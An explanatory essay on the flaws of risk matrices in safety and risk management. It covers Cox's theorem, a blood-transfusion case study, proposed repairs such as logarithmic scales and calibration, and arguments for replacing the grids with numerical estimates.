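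Negative correlation makes a complete reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. On Cox's line, hazards with moderate likelihood and moderate severity have the largest expected losses, but the grid rates them below the extremes. If the moderate hazards had the smallest expected losses instead, the same grid could rank them correctly. For example, severity and probability are negatively correlated across three hazards with values of (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1). Their expected losses are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09, and the grid correctly rates the second hazard low and the other two medium.

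Larger grids also have cells that cut across equal-risk lines, so Julian Talbot's objection that people rarely use two-by-two grids matters less than it seems to. A better design does help. The three-by-three grid that satisfies all of Cox's conditions, with cuts at one third and two thirds, ranks the hazards on his line without any reversals. It avoids them by rating eight out of nine of those hazards green, so a team would learn very little from it.

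### Fewer than one pair in ten

Cox also claims that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix will seldom give a correct and unambiguous answer about which is larger. His example of how seldom is "less than 10%" of pairs. Talbot replied that no tool can do much better. The figure depends heavily on requiring the comparisons to be unambiguous and on selecting the pairs at random.

Under weak consistency, the colours guarantee the order of two hazards only if one is red and the other is green. Two hazards of the same colour are tied, and a yellow hazard may be larger or smaller than a green one. If hazards are spread evenly over the two-by-two grid, the chance that two picked at random are one red and one green is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%. The chance is about 12% for the three-by-three grid that satisfies Cox's conditions and 22% for the four-by-four one. It is zero for hazards on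 Cox's line.

Real hazards are not evenly spread, and a log usually has many small ones and few large ones. The imaginary log of 200 hazards has 14 rated HIGH, 78 rated MEDIUM and 108 rated LOW. Of its 19,900 pairs, only 14 × 108 = 1,512, or 7.6%, consist of a HIGH and a LOW. That share is in line with Cox's figure, but counting all of these pairs as correctly ordered is generous, because it assumes that every HIGH hazard really is larger than every LOW one. Another 45% of the pairs have the same rating, and the rest have neighbouring ratings.

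The figure understates how well the grid performs, because a comparison can be right without being guaranteed. When hazards are spread evenly over the two-by-two grid, the ratings guarantee the order of 12.5% of pairs but rank almost 58% correctly. For sorting a long list, the larger number is more relevant. The guarantee matters more for risk acceptance, where a manager signs for one particular hazard and gains little from knowing that the grid usually ranks others correctly.

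### Replies to the bottom-row lemma

A later Eight to Late post, *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), points out that the theorem rests on tacit assumptions as well as the three conditions. The bottom-row lemma relies on one of these, that the bottom row reaches down to zero, and step 3 of the proof fails without it.

If the lowest row instead runs from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the most severe column starts at $1 billion, every hazard in the corner cell has an expected loss of at least $1,000. The cell can then be red without breaking weak consistency, as long as no green cell contains an expected loss of $1,000 or more. Some published likelihood bands have such a floor. One Ministry of Defence example runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 per year on one site.

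This reply is mathematically sound, but it doesn't settle where to put a hazard rarer than the floor. If the organisation adds a row for everything rarer, the new row reaches down to zero and the lemma applies to it. If assessors put the rarer hazard in the lowest existing row, that row has no floor in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues did this in their own study when they put HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, in their lowest frequency row. That row starts at one in a million, and they gave HTLV a frequency of 0.8 in a million. The gap is trivial there, but it could be large for the wing crack.

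Another way to resist the lemma is to reject expected loss as the measure of risk. Glen Alleman, a commenter on the first post who mentions working on crewed spaceflight, objected that probability and impact are both uncertain, each with a range of possible values, so multiplying two single numbers is wrong. The blogger agreed in principle, but replied that the full range of values is often hard to obtain and that Cox's results apply to anyone who falls back on a formula such as probability times impact.

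Giving large losses extra weight doesn't help either. The small firm that dreads losing $1 million might treat that loss as $50 million, but at a low enough probability the weighted expected loss is still smaller than that of any green hazard. The lemma applies unless an organisation refuses to accept some outcome at any probability above zero, in which case it doesn't need a likelihood axis for that outcome.

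However, the two-by-two example is weaker if large losses get extra weight. If the firm squares the severity before multiplying, a medium hazard with severity 0.55 and probability 0.20 scores about 0.061, and a low hazard with severity 0.30 and probability 0.45 scores about 0.041, so the grid now has them in the right order. The lemmas therefore hold for almost any sensible measure of risk, but the complete reversal is specific to expected loss.

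### Twelve infections in donated blood

Cox's line is an invented relationship, and Vatanpour and colleagues wanted to know whether real hazards behave the same way. They chose infections from blood transfusions because frequency data exist and the worst infections should be the rarest. They took the frequency of 12 infections among Canadian blood donors from public health reports covering 1987 to 1996. They found no donor figures for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, so they used its frequency in the whole population, which probably overstates the risk.

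The frequencies ran from 0.8 in a million for HTLV to 90% for Epstein-Barr virus. The researchers put each infection into one of six frequency rows and one of five severity columns, adapted from National Health Service criteria. They also gave each severity category a number, from 10 for very low to 100,000 for very high, so they could multiply it by the frequency and compare the result with the colour of the infection's cell.

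Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which meets Cox's condition for when a grid can misorder risks. Yet the grid did not misorder any of the 12 risks. Cytomegalovirus and Epstein-Barr virus were yellow, with expected losses of 40 and 90. The other ten were green, and the largest expected loss among them was 3, for TT virus, which has the lowest severity score but infects 30% of donors.

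Range compression was severe in the green group, where expected losses ran from about 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. The group included HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which have the highest severity score but were so rare in the data that they got the same colour as TT virus.

The curve the researchers fitted to their data helps explain why the reversal did not appear. The curve is log risk = 1.99 + 2.01 log *f* + 0.24 (log *f*)², where *f* is frequency. Because the squared term is positive, the risk is lowest in the middle, at a frequency of about one in 15,000, and rises towards both ends. On Cox's line, the risk is highest in the middle. The infections therefore had the negative correlation that Cox warned about, but not the shape that makes every comparison wrong.

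Vatanpour and colleagues had to generate data to get a misordering. They had no infections with frequencies between roughly one in 30,000 and one in 100, so they calculated four artificial data points from the outer limits of their curve's predictions for that gap. Two of these were yellow, with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.5, well below the expected loss of 3 for TT virus, which is green.

The researchers present this as a demonstration of Cox's concern, and it does show that their grid can misorder hazards. But the two artificial infections are far from typical of the data, with expected losses about 30 times and ten times what the fitted curve gives for their frequencies. The error also comes from how the researchers coloured the grid. They made the cell for TT virus green and the cells for the two artificial infections yellow, even though the TT virus cell lies on a higher equal-risk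 diagonal. Negative correlation may make such pairs more common, but any pair in those cells would be in the wrong order, regardless of the other infections in the data.

### How far the severity scores matter

The frequencies in the study come from data, but the severity scores are the researchers' own judgement. They counted each severity category as ten times worse than the one below, which makes a very high severity infection 10,000 times worse than a very low one. Other steps would be just as easy to defend. The table keeps the lowest score at 10 and recalculates the expected losses for steps of 2 and 100:

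| Step between categories | HIV (green) | TT virus (green) | Cytomegalovirus (yellow) | Epstein-Barr virus (yellow) | Largest green loss divided by smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 3 | 8 | 18 | about 47,000 |
| 10 (used in the study) | 0.1 | 3 | 40 | 90 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3 | 400 | 900 | about 38,000 |

The correlation of −0.81 would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Range compression would also remain. The factor of 1,000 depends on the scores themselves, but it is at least about 490 for any equal step between the categories.

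It is less certain that the grid avoids misordering. With hundredfold steps in severity, HIV is green but has a larger expected loss than both yellow infections, so the grid misorders real hazards. HIV has a frequency of one in a million and cytomegalovirus has a frequency of 40%, so HIV has the larger expected loss if one case is more than 400,000 times as bad as a case of cytomegalovirus. In the study, a case of HIV was rated 1,000 times as bad.

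A ratio of 400,000 would mean, for example, counting a death from HIV as a $10 million loss and a cytomegalovirus infection as a $25 loss. Twenty-five dollars seems too little for an infection in the study's low severity category, which covers patients who spend one to three extra days in hospital. But many people who catch cytomegalovirus never notice it. The study's finding probably holds under reasonable changes to the scores, but not by a wide enough margin to settle the matter.

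It also has only 12 hazards, and its frequencies measure how many donors carry an infection, not how many patients fall ill from a transfusion. It is still a useful correction to the 2008 paper. At least for these hazards, a strong negative correlation was not enough to make a grid worse than guessing, and range compression was the more obvious fault.

### Cox's own conclusion

Vatanpour and colleagues advise users to consider how likelihood and severity are likely to be correlated before they trust a matrix and, where they have data, to check the ratings against calculated risks. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. He also argued that organisations cannot spend their safety budgets effectively using the categories alone. The colours leave out what each remedy costs and how well it works. Padding the door frame for $50 might prevent most of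 a $10,000 expected loss, while spending $50 on the winch, which has the higher rating, would not reduce its risk at all.

Even so, Cox concluded that the matrix should be used "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments"; he did not propose abolishing it. Julian Talbot says he agrees with that conclusion and complains that many people read the paper as a condemnation. For the wing crack, a careful explanation would state, next to the MEDIUM rating, how likely the failure would have to be for the crack to become a bigger risk than the winch.

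## The case for repairing the matrix

Cox got his complete reversal from a two-by-two grid with evenly spaced scales. People who would repair the matrix argue that most of its faults come from design choices like these, which a company can change. Prince (2005) complained in *Developing and Using Risk Matrices* that safety engineers often develop and use matrices incorrectly, causing confusion and poor safety management. According to *Designing Risk Matrices*, a note from the American process safety consultancy Primatech, chemical companies have no standard to follow, so they design their grids by intuition.

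### Numbers for the categories

The simplest repair is to define the categories with numbers. Primatech considers labels such as "high" and "low" of little use beyond rough screening, because team members interpret them differently. It advises companies to give each category a numerical range that doesn't overlap with the others, and to define both ends of each axis so that the matrix covers every hazard the team might meet.

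A matrix with too few categories puts very different hazards in the same cell, but if there are too many, the team can't decide between neighbouring rows. The imaginary transport aircraft is hard to fit on one grid because its three hazards range from 500 bumps in an aircraft's lifetime to one crash in a million lifetimes, and from a $20 loss to a $300 million one. A grid with tenfold steps would need nine rows and eight columns to hold them. A five-by-five grid with tenfold steps suits a narrower range of hazards, such as the accidents at one chemical plant.

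### A five-by-five grid with tenfold steps

Tenfold steps between categories make the axes logarithmic, so each category covers the same ratio rather than the same amount. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that these axes better separate hazards whose risks differ enormously, and illustrates this with a hypothetical example.

Here is a grid for an imaginary chemical plant. The number in each cell is the sum of its row number and column number.

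| Frequency per year | 1: $10,000 to $100,000 | 2: $100,000 to $1 million | 3: $1 million to $10 million | 4: $10 million to $100 million | 5: $100 million to $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5: 1 in 10 to 1 | 6 Yellow | 7 Yellow | 8 Red | 9 Red | 10 Red |
| 4: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5 Green | 6 Yellow | 7 Yellow | 8 Red | 9 Red |
| 3: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 Green | 5 Green | 6 Yellow | 7 Yellow | 8 Red |
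| 2: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 Green | 4 Green | 5 Green | 6 Yellow | 7 Yellow |
| 1: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 Green | 3 Green | 4 Green | 5 Green | 6 Yellow |

A hazard in row *i* and column *j* has a frequency *p* whose base-10 logarithm is between *i* − 6 and *i* − 5, and a loss *L* whose logarithm is between *j* + 3 and *j* + 4. The expected loss is *pL*, so its logarithm is the sum of these two and lies between *i* + *j* − 3 and *i* + *j* − 1. The sum of the category numbers, minus 2, therefore gives the logarithm of expected loss to within one unit.

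When both scales rise in tenfold steps, each cell covers a hundredfold range of expected loss. Cells with a sum of 6 cover $1,000 to $100,000 a year, and cells with a sum of 7 cover $10,000 to $1 million, so the two diagonals overlap between $10,000 and $100,000. Cells with a sum of 8 start at $100,000, where the range for 6 ends.

The matrix can therefore misorder two hazards only if they are on neighbouring diagonals, and the hazard with the lower sum then has at most ten times the expected loss of the other. Such errors should also be fairly rare. If hazards are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, the matrix will put two hazards from neighbouring diagonals in the wrong order one time in 24.

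Suppose one of the plant's storage tanks could rupture, causing a $900 million loss, and engineers expect this once in 40,000 years. The table compares this rupture with two ordinary hazards, and with the same rupture if inspectors find corrosion and raise the estimated frequency to once in 20 years. The last column shows where each hazard falls in an evenly spaced grid with five rows, each 0.2 a year high, and five columns, each $200 million wide.

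| Hazard | Loss | Expected loss per year | Row and column, tenfold grid | Sum | Product | Row and column, evenly spaced grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump seal leak, once in 2 years | $40,000 | $20,000 | 5, 1 | 6 | 5 | 3, 1 |
| Warehouse fire, once in 200 years | $5 million | $25,000 | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 1, 1 |
| Tank rupture, once in 40,000 years | $900 million | $22,500 | 1, 5 | 6 | 5 | 1, 5 |
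| Tank rupture, once in 20 years | $900 million | $45 million | 4, 5 | 9 | 20 | 1, 5 |

The corrosion makes the expected loss 2,000 times larger, but the rupture stays in the same cell of the evenly spaced grid, along with every other $900 million accident that happens less than once in five years. If that grid follows Cox's conditions, its whole bottom row is green, so the rupture gets the lowest rating both before and after the corrosion. In the tenfold grid, its rating changes from yellow to red.

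Tenfold steps don't help much if the company then multiplies the category numbers, as many do. Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, a presentation to chemical engineers, criticises this practice and recommends logarithmic axes. Multiplying gives the warehouse fire a score of 9 and the rare tank rupture a score of 5, though their expected losses are nearly equal. It also ranks the cell in row 2, column 3 (product 6) above the rupture's cell, whose range of expected losses is ten times higher. Multiplication overrates the middle of the grid relative to the corners, including the corner for rare catastrophes.

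### Colours along equal-risk lines

Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, summarise recommendations that Duijm published in 2015, including logarithmic scales and colours that never show less risk as likelihood or consequence rises. With logarithmic scales, a designer can draw the colours along the diagonals.

In the plant's grid, green hazards have expected losses of at most $10,000 a year and red ones at least $100,000, which satisfies weak consistency. One yellow diagonal would be enough for that, but betweenness requires the second. With only one, a small rise in both frequency and loss could move a hazard through the corner of a cell from green straight to red. The yellow cells in the bottom row and left column violate Cox's stricter theorem, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to distinguish a possible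 $900 million accident from a trivial one.

Colours that follow the diagonals also make the rating less sensitive to how a team describes a hazard. Porter, Lato and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges with use of risk matrices for geohazard risk management*, give the example of rocks falling onto a road. Debris lands on the road about once in 75 years, with an expected 0.042 deaths each time, which is about one death in 1,800 years. A team could log this hazard as debris on the road or as a fatal accident.

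The paper includes two hypothetical matrices, an ordinary five-by-five one and a six-by-six one with tenfold steps and matching diagonals. In the ordinary matrix, the fatal accident is rated High. The debris is rated Low if the team treats 0.042 deaths as equivalent to a lost-time accident. That equivalence is a guess, because the matrix has no column for a fraction of a death. In the six-by-six matrix, both descriptions are rated Moderate.

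The ordinary matrix also has a single row for everything rarer than once in 100 years. Porter and colleagues often see this in company matrices. An accident that kills more than ten people is rated High whether it happens once in 200 years or once in 100,000, so a company can spend heavily on making it rarer without changing its rating. In the six-by-six matrix, the same reduction in frequency lowers the rating from High to Moderate.

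### Calibration to a tolerable risk

Even a well-coloured matrix gives only relative priorities unless someone decides how much risk is tolerable. Calibrating it means choosing that limit first, then setting each cell's colour or required action to match.

The usual mistake, according to Primatech's *Calibration of Risk Matrices*, is to apply a whole site's limit to each accident scenario separately. Suppose the limit for a site is one fatal accident in 1,000 years. If its matrix allows each of 100 scenarios that frequency, the site could have a fatal accident every ten years with every scenario still rated acceptable. The site's operator should instead divide the limit by the number of scenarios, which gives each a limit of one fatal accident in 100,000 years.

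One of Baybutt's example matrices has the same limit for a single death. The tolerable frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, down to one in 100 million years for an accident that kills up to 1,000 people. Cells above the limit contain a number instead of a colour. The number is much more useful to an engineer than the word HIGH because it gives the reduction needed. A 3 means that the company must make the accident 1,000 times less likely, for example by adding independent safeguards.

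Dividing the limit also answers the earlier objection that many medium risks can add up to a large one without any cell showing it. If all 100 scenarios are within their limits, the total is within the site's limit. This only works for hazards on the list, though, and accident splitting can still defeat it. If a team splits one fire into ten scenarios, each is a tenth as likely, but the limit per scenario falls only from one in 100,000 to about one in 109,000. The fire may then pass without any improvement in safety.

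Calibration also makes it harder to use one matrix across a company. Primatech concludes that each facility and process needs its own, because the number of scenarios varies. Nicholls and Carroll advise against plotting different groups of people on one matrix. They report that the UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for the public. A large company could end up with dozens of matrices, which would make it hard to compare risks across the business at a glance.

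The worst severity column also needs at least one row where no further action is necessary. Primatech points out that another safeguard usually makes an accident less likely but no less severe, so if even the least likely row requires action, no number of safeguards will be enough. But a cell that requires no action gives the team a strong incentive to claim that its worst accident belongs there.

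### A ceiling on severity

The top severity column in many matrices has no upper limit. In MIL-STD-882E it covers any loss of $10 million or more, and even the six-by-six matrix from Porter and colleagues ends with "more than 10 fatalities".

If the last column has no upper limit, the sums in that column no longer correspond to expected loss. Suppose the last column of the plant's grid were "$100 million or more", and a tank rupture next to a town would cost $50 billion and happen once in 40,000 years. Its expected loss would be $1.25 million a year, but its cell would have a sum of 6, which is supposed to mean $100,000 at most.

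A matrix can be repaired by setting an upper limit on the most severe consequence column and deciding in advance what to do with anything above it. One option is to add another column. Another is to borrow from the graphs of accident frequency against deaths that Hong Kong uses for landslides and some North American organisations use for dams. Porter and colleagues reproduce one with a separate region for very unlikely accidents that could kill more than 1,000 people. Accidents in that region are neither acceptable nor unacceptable by default, but require "intense scrutiny". For a rare catastrophe, requiring scrutiny is probably better than assigning any colour in the matrix.

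A ceiling may be hard to choose because losses from some hazards have a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are more common than a normal or exponential distribution predicts. Porter and colleagues warn that extreme cases may dominate the total risk from landslides and earthquakes. A team that rates the "reasonably credible" landslide could put it in a moderate column and leave out most of the expected loss.

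### Showing uncertainty

The repairs so far assume that the team can estimate a frequency to within a factor of ten, which it may not be able to do for the tank rupture. If the true frequency could be 100 times higher than the estimate of once in 40,000 years, the rupture might belong in row 3 and be rated red.

Duijm proposed replacing the dot on the matrix with a box that covers the plausible range of likelihood and consequence. Goerlandt and Reniers like the simplicity but point out that he doesn't define the edges of the box precisely. A manager also can't tell from a wide box why it is wide.

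Some researchers distinguish uncertainty about whether an event will happen, which a probability can express, from weakness in the evidence behind that probability. Two hazards may both have an estimated probability of one in 1,000, even though one estimate comes from decades of records and the other from a crude model. They therefore plot each hazard as a bubble, which is larger when the evidence is weaker.

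Rating the evidence is also difficult. The usual scheme gives one overall rating of low, medium or high uncertainty, based on assumptions, data, expert agreement and models. Goerlandt and Reniers checked all 16 combinations of good and poor evidence across these four factors. Under one published wording, 14 of them could be rated low, medium or high. Another wording removes the ambiguity by rating all 14 medium, but this gives the reader very little information.

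They propose putting a small set of traffic lights next to each hazard, one for each type of evidence. A light is grey if the analyst did not use that type. Likelihood and consequence can have separate lights. Separate lights would suit the tank rupture, where engineers may have good models of the explosion but hardly any data on how often such tanks fail. In a second design, a coloured star shows how far the result could change if the assumptions are wrong.

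These displays would stop a manager from mistaking a hunch for a measurement, but a company still needs a rule for acting on hunches, such as sending a hazard to detailed analysis if any part of its box is in a red cell. With eight lights for each hazard, a chart of 20 hazards also has 160 lights, so a manager can no longer understand it in two seconds.

Goerlandt and Reniers also limit their proposals to diagrams with continuous axes, which have no cells. Duijm recommended such diagrams over matrices too. It is hard to say whether using these diagrams repairs the matrix or replaces it.

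### Weather warnings that forecasters can score

Weather forecasters have an advantage over most users of risk matrices because they soon find out whether they were right. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology use this feedback to repair the matrices that several weather services rely on to choose between yellow, orange and red warnings.

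They found two faults in the matrix that the UK Met Office publishes. Some cells in its bottom row are yellow, and that row has no lower limit. Taken literally, the matrix calls for a permanent yellow warning, because even the smallest chance of severe weather falls in that row. The Met Office avoids this in practice by requiring some positive likelihood before it warns.

The matrix's other fault is that its severity categories appear to be separate, so that "moderate" excludes "severe". Suppose a weather service warns only when some category has a probability of at least 10%. A forecast of 9% moderate, 9% severe and 9% extreme produces no warning, while a less threatening forecast of 11% moderate and nothing worse produces a yellow one. Taggart and Wilke therefore nest the categories, as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The first forecast then gives a 27% chance of moderate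 weather or worse, so the service issues a warning.

The forecaster rates the likelihood of every category except the mildest and issues the highest warning level that any of them reaches. The bottom row and left column always mean no warning, and the level can never fall as likelihood or severity rises. In the paper's example for Sydney, a forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain in a day, which is yellow. But more than 200 mm is also "possible" (a 10% to 40% chance), which is orange, so the forecaster issues an orange warning. A forecaster who rated only the most likely kind of heavy rain would have issued a yellow warning. Safety engineers have the same problem when they must choose one outcome of a fire to rate.

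The matrix also has a scoring rule. For each severity category and each probability threshold *t*, the forecaster says either that the probability is at least *t* or that it is lower. A false alarm carries a penalty of *t*, a miss carries a penalty of 1 − *t*, and a correct call carries none. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, saying "at least *t*" has an expected penalty of *t*(1 − *p*), and saying "lower" has an expected penalty of (1 − *t*)*p*. The first is smaller exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honestly.

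In the example, Sydney received 136 mm of rain. On a scale where lower is better, the forecaster who issued the orange warning scores 0.5, and one who called every category unlikely scores 1.8.

The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. If residents of a hypothetical river town consider a missed extreme flood four times as bad as a false alarm, the town should issue a red warning when the probability of such a flood reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This is another form of calibration, and it is more transparent than choosing colours that look right.

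Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days of temperatures. Two simulated forecasters had the same information as the best one, but one warned too readily and the other too reluctantly, and both scored about 5% worse. A score like this could discourage experts from shading their estimates to avoid attention, something the Ministry of Defence worries about.

They also applied the method to rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in Queensland on 17 December 2023, using 177 rain gauges. A set of 51 European forecasts beat the two other systems at each lead time, though all three mostly missed the heavy rain on one stretch of coast. One day of one storm can't establish which system is better, and the authors present the case only as an illustration.

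They say the framework suits any kind of risk management, as long as the matrix is an adequate model of the risk. The logic of the rules carries over to rare failures, but the scoring depends on outcomes. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the tank will rupture more often than once in 10,000 years. The engineer who says it will gets a penalty of 0.0001 for each year without a rupture. After 30 such years, that engineer's penalties total 0.003 and the other's total zero, so the engineer who gave the lower rating has a slightly better score, whoever is right.

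### What the repairs leave unsolved

The criticism that matrices are worse than guessing largely does not apply to a grid with tenfold steps and matching diagonals. Such a grid can still misorder risks, but only within a known limit if the estimates are in the right rows and columns. Range compression remains and is worse in the colours than in the cells, since green in the plant's grid covers risks from 10 cents to $10,000 a year. Users should therefore sort risks by the sum and treat the colour as a summary.

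Other objections would apply to a grid of any shape. Cox objected to using the colours to set budgets because they leave out what a remedy costs and how much it would help. A grid with one dot per hazard also cannot show the combined effect of hazards that share a cause. Porter and colleagues note that one storm or earthquake can set off several landslides at once, and the combined disruption may cost more than if the landslides had happened separately.

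The repairs may also take away what people like about the matrix. In their Lund University master's thesis, *Recommendations for Improving the Use of Risk Matrices in Coarse Risk Analyses*, Selitski and Roos (2023) compared 15 improvements proposed in the literature with company documents and interviews with practitioners, and found that only six seemed practical. Most of these were modest, such as telling users about the tool's limits and explaining how to rank hazards in the same cell. The rejected ones generally took too long or made the matrix too complicated. One of the six was to avoid using many different matrices in a company without a clear reason, which is hard to combine with calibrating a matrix separately for every facility.

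### If you have the numbers, why use the grid?

Those who would abolish the matrix reply that the team can put the tank rupture in row 1 only if it judges that the rupture happens between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. A team that can make that judgment can write down the range and multiply it by the loss. Putting the rupture in a cell adds no information and loses some, because a rupture expected once in 11,000 years then looks the same as one expected once in 90,000 years.

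People who favor repairing the matrix can answer that choosing a row requires less knowledge than giving a number. Engineers may be confident that a rupture is rarer than once in 10,000 years without having any basis for choosing 40,000 over 60,000, and a precise figure would look more reliable than it is. This is a good argument against single numbers but a weak one against ranges, because engineers who think the true figure is somewhere between once in 4,000 and once in 80,000 years can record exactly that. With the matrix, they have to choose one of two rows.

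A better argument for the matrix is that it can display numbers someone has already worked out. Nicholls and Carroll recommend it for showing the results of a fully quantified study to people with less expertise. A company can also agree on what each cell requires before anyone knows which hazards will be expensive to fix. But a table of numerical limits could also set these requirements, and a simple chart could display the numbers.

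Several people who want to repair the matrix seem to accept part of the case for abolishing it. Porter and colleagues usually prefer numerical methods and discuss matrices because their clients want them. Baybutt concludes that a matrix gives only an approximate estimate and that more quantitative methods may be worthwhile. Even Julian Talbot wants users to calculate the expected monetary value of each remedy, or an equivalent, alongside the matrix.

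Neither side has much evidence about results. The SPE article reports finding no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Baybutt lists the lack of validation among the problems in process safety. The repairs make a matrix more consistent with the estimates that go into it, but this may not lead to better decisions. For the plant, the safest course is to keep the estimated ranges in the hazard log and use a spreadsheet to draw the grid from them, so that the analysts can still see the difference between once in 11,000 years and once in 90,000.

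## The case for replacing the matrix with numerical estimates

Once a company keeps ranges for probability and loss in its hazard log, it can calculate with them directly and no longer needs the grid. Some critics want companies to drop the grid altogether. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) argues that the oil industry should do so because matrices produce arbitrary rankings and no redesign can prevent this. The SPE article quoted in earlier sections, JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), summarizes that paper.

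A search of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online library for papers on risk matrices returned 527 results. The researchers discarded 120 papers from before 2000, kept those that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed papers that repeated an example, which left 30. Because they chose only papers by supporters, the sample shows how supporters build matrices, but not how often oil companies misuse them.

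All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight of them share a layout that, in one example, colors a 5% chance of losing $250 million yellow and a 45% chance of losing $25 million red, although the first has the larger expected loss ($12.5 million versus $11.25 million).

### The direction of the numbers

Thomas and colleagues also report three faults that they believe nobody had described before. They demonstrate the faults on a typical six-by-six industry matrix, using the example of a well that loses fluid during drilling. The possible outcomes are severe fluid loss, a problem controlling the pressure in the well, and a blowout, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably.

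Most of the 30 papers number their categories so that 6 is the worst, but in five of them 1 is the worst. Many companies then multiply the likelihood and consequence scores. The table shows both numbering versions, with expected losses calculated from the midpoint of each loss range. The blowout category has no upper limit, so the paper assumes a midpoint of $50 million.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Upwards (highest score is worst) | Downwards (lowest score is worst) |
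| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The blowout ranks last if the company numbers upwards and first if it numbers downwards. Numbering upwards, the more common choice, ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses.

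This reversal comes from multiplying the scores and disappears if the company adds them. The sums are 9, 8 and 8 when scoring upwards and 5, 6 and 6 when scoring downwards, so severe fluid losses rank first both ways. The drilling article that supplied the example treated cells on the same diagonal as equal, which amounts to adding. Thomas and colleagues multiplied because that is more common. Adding still gives the wrong answer here, because the categories don't rise in equal ratios, but a grid with tenfold steps avoids both problems. The finding is therefore good evidence against the common practice of multiplying scores, but only weak evidence against all grids.

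### The position of the boundaries

To test how much the boundaries matter, Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability category at 1% or less and made each later boundary *n* times the one before. They then varied *n* and left the estimates alone. These are the scores for three nearly identical values of *n*, with the categories numbered upwards:

| *n* | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problem | Blowout |
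| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

When *n* rises from 2.15 to 2.20, one boundary moves from 9.9% to 10.6%, passing the well-control problem's 10% probability, and the problem drops from first to last in the ranking. At 2.25, another boundary passes the blowout's 5% probability, and the blowout drops to last.

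Adding the scores doesn't fix this. The three sums are all 10 at *n* = 2.15, but only severe fluid losses still have a 10 at *n* = 2.25. Any scale with categories will have hazards near a boundary that someone had to choose. In a grid with tenfold steps, the resulting errors have a known limit. Swapping the first two outcomes also matters little, since their expected losses are almost equal, but putting the blowout last is a real mistake.

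### Distorted distances

The remaining fault is that the scores misrepresent how much two hazards differ. Thomas and colleagues measure this with a "lie factor", the percentage change in the real quantity divided by the percentage change in the score, an idea taken from the study of statistical graphics. In the drilling matrix, category 3 covers losses from $250,000 to $1 million and category 4 covers losses from $1 million to $5 million. The midpoint rises from $625,000 to $3 million, or 380%, while the score rises from 3 to 4, or 33.3%. The lie factor is therefore 380/33.3, or 11.4.

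Of the nine papers for which average lie factors were estimated, one had a factor of 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probabilities, while another had factors of only 1 and 3.

The lie factor unfairly penalizes logarithmic scales. In the chemical plant's grid from the last section, it is 9 for a step from column 1 to column 2 and 36 for a step from column 4 to column 5, even though the column numbers correctly represent the logarithm of the loss. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that proportional graphics are difficult for this kind of data, and say that a logarithmic plot is different because it treats all the data the same way. By that standard, a grid with tenfold steps is acceptable as long as readers know that 5 means ten times as much as 4.

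The top category is harder to justify because it has no upper limit. In the drilling matrix, it covers every loss above $20 million, so a $20 million accident gets essentially the same rating as a $50 billion one. The larger figure is 2,500 times the smaller and is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Adding columns for larger losses helps only if someone first thinks of a $50 billion accident. Estimating a range of losses at least makes the team consider how bad the accident could get.

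### Why ordinal scores cannot be multiplied

Krisper makes a more general argument against scores, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Multiplication makes sense on a ratio scale, such as litres or dollars, where 4 is twice as much as 2, but not on an ordinal scale.

In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car scores 6 (impact 2 × frequency 3) and the plane scores 4 (impact 4 × frequency 1), so the scores rank the car above the plane. Krisper says the car leaks about 100 litres a year and the plane twice as much. But half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car, and the ranking is worse than he claims.

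If the company numbered its top impact category 10 instead of 4, the categories would stay in the same order, but the plane would score 10 and rank above the car. Both numbers are equally valid on an ordinal scale, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

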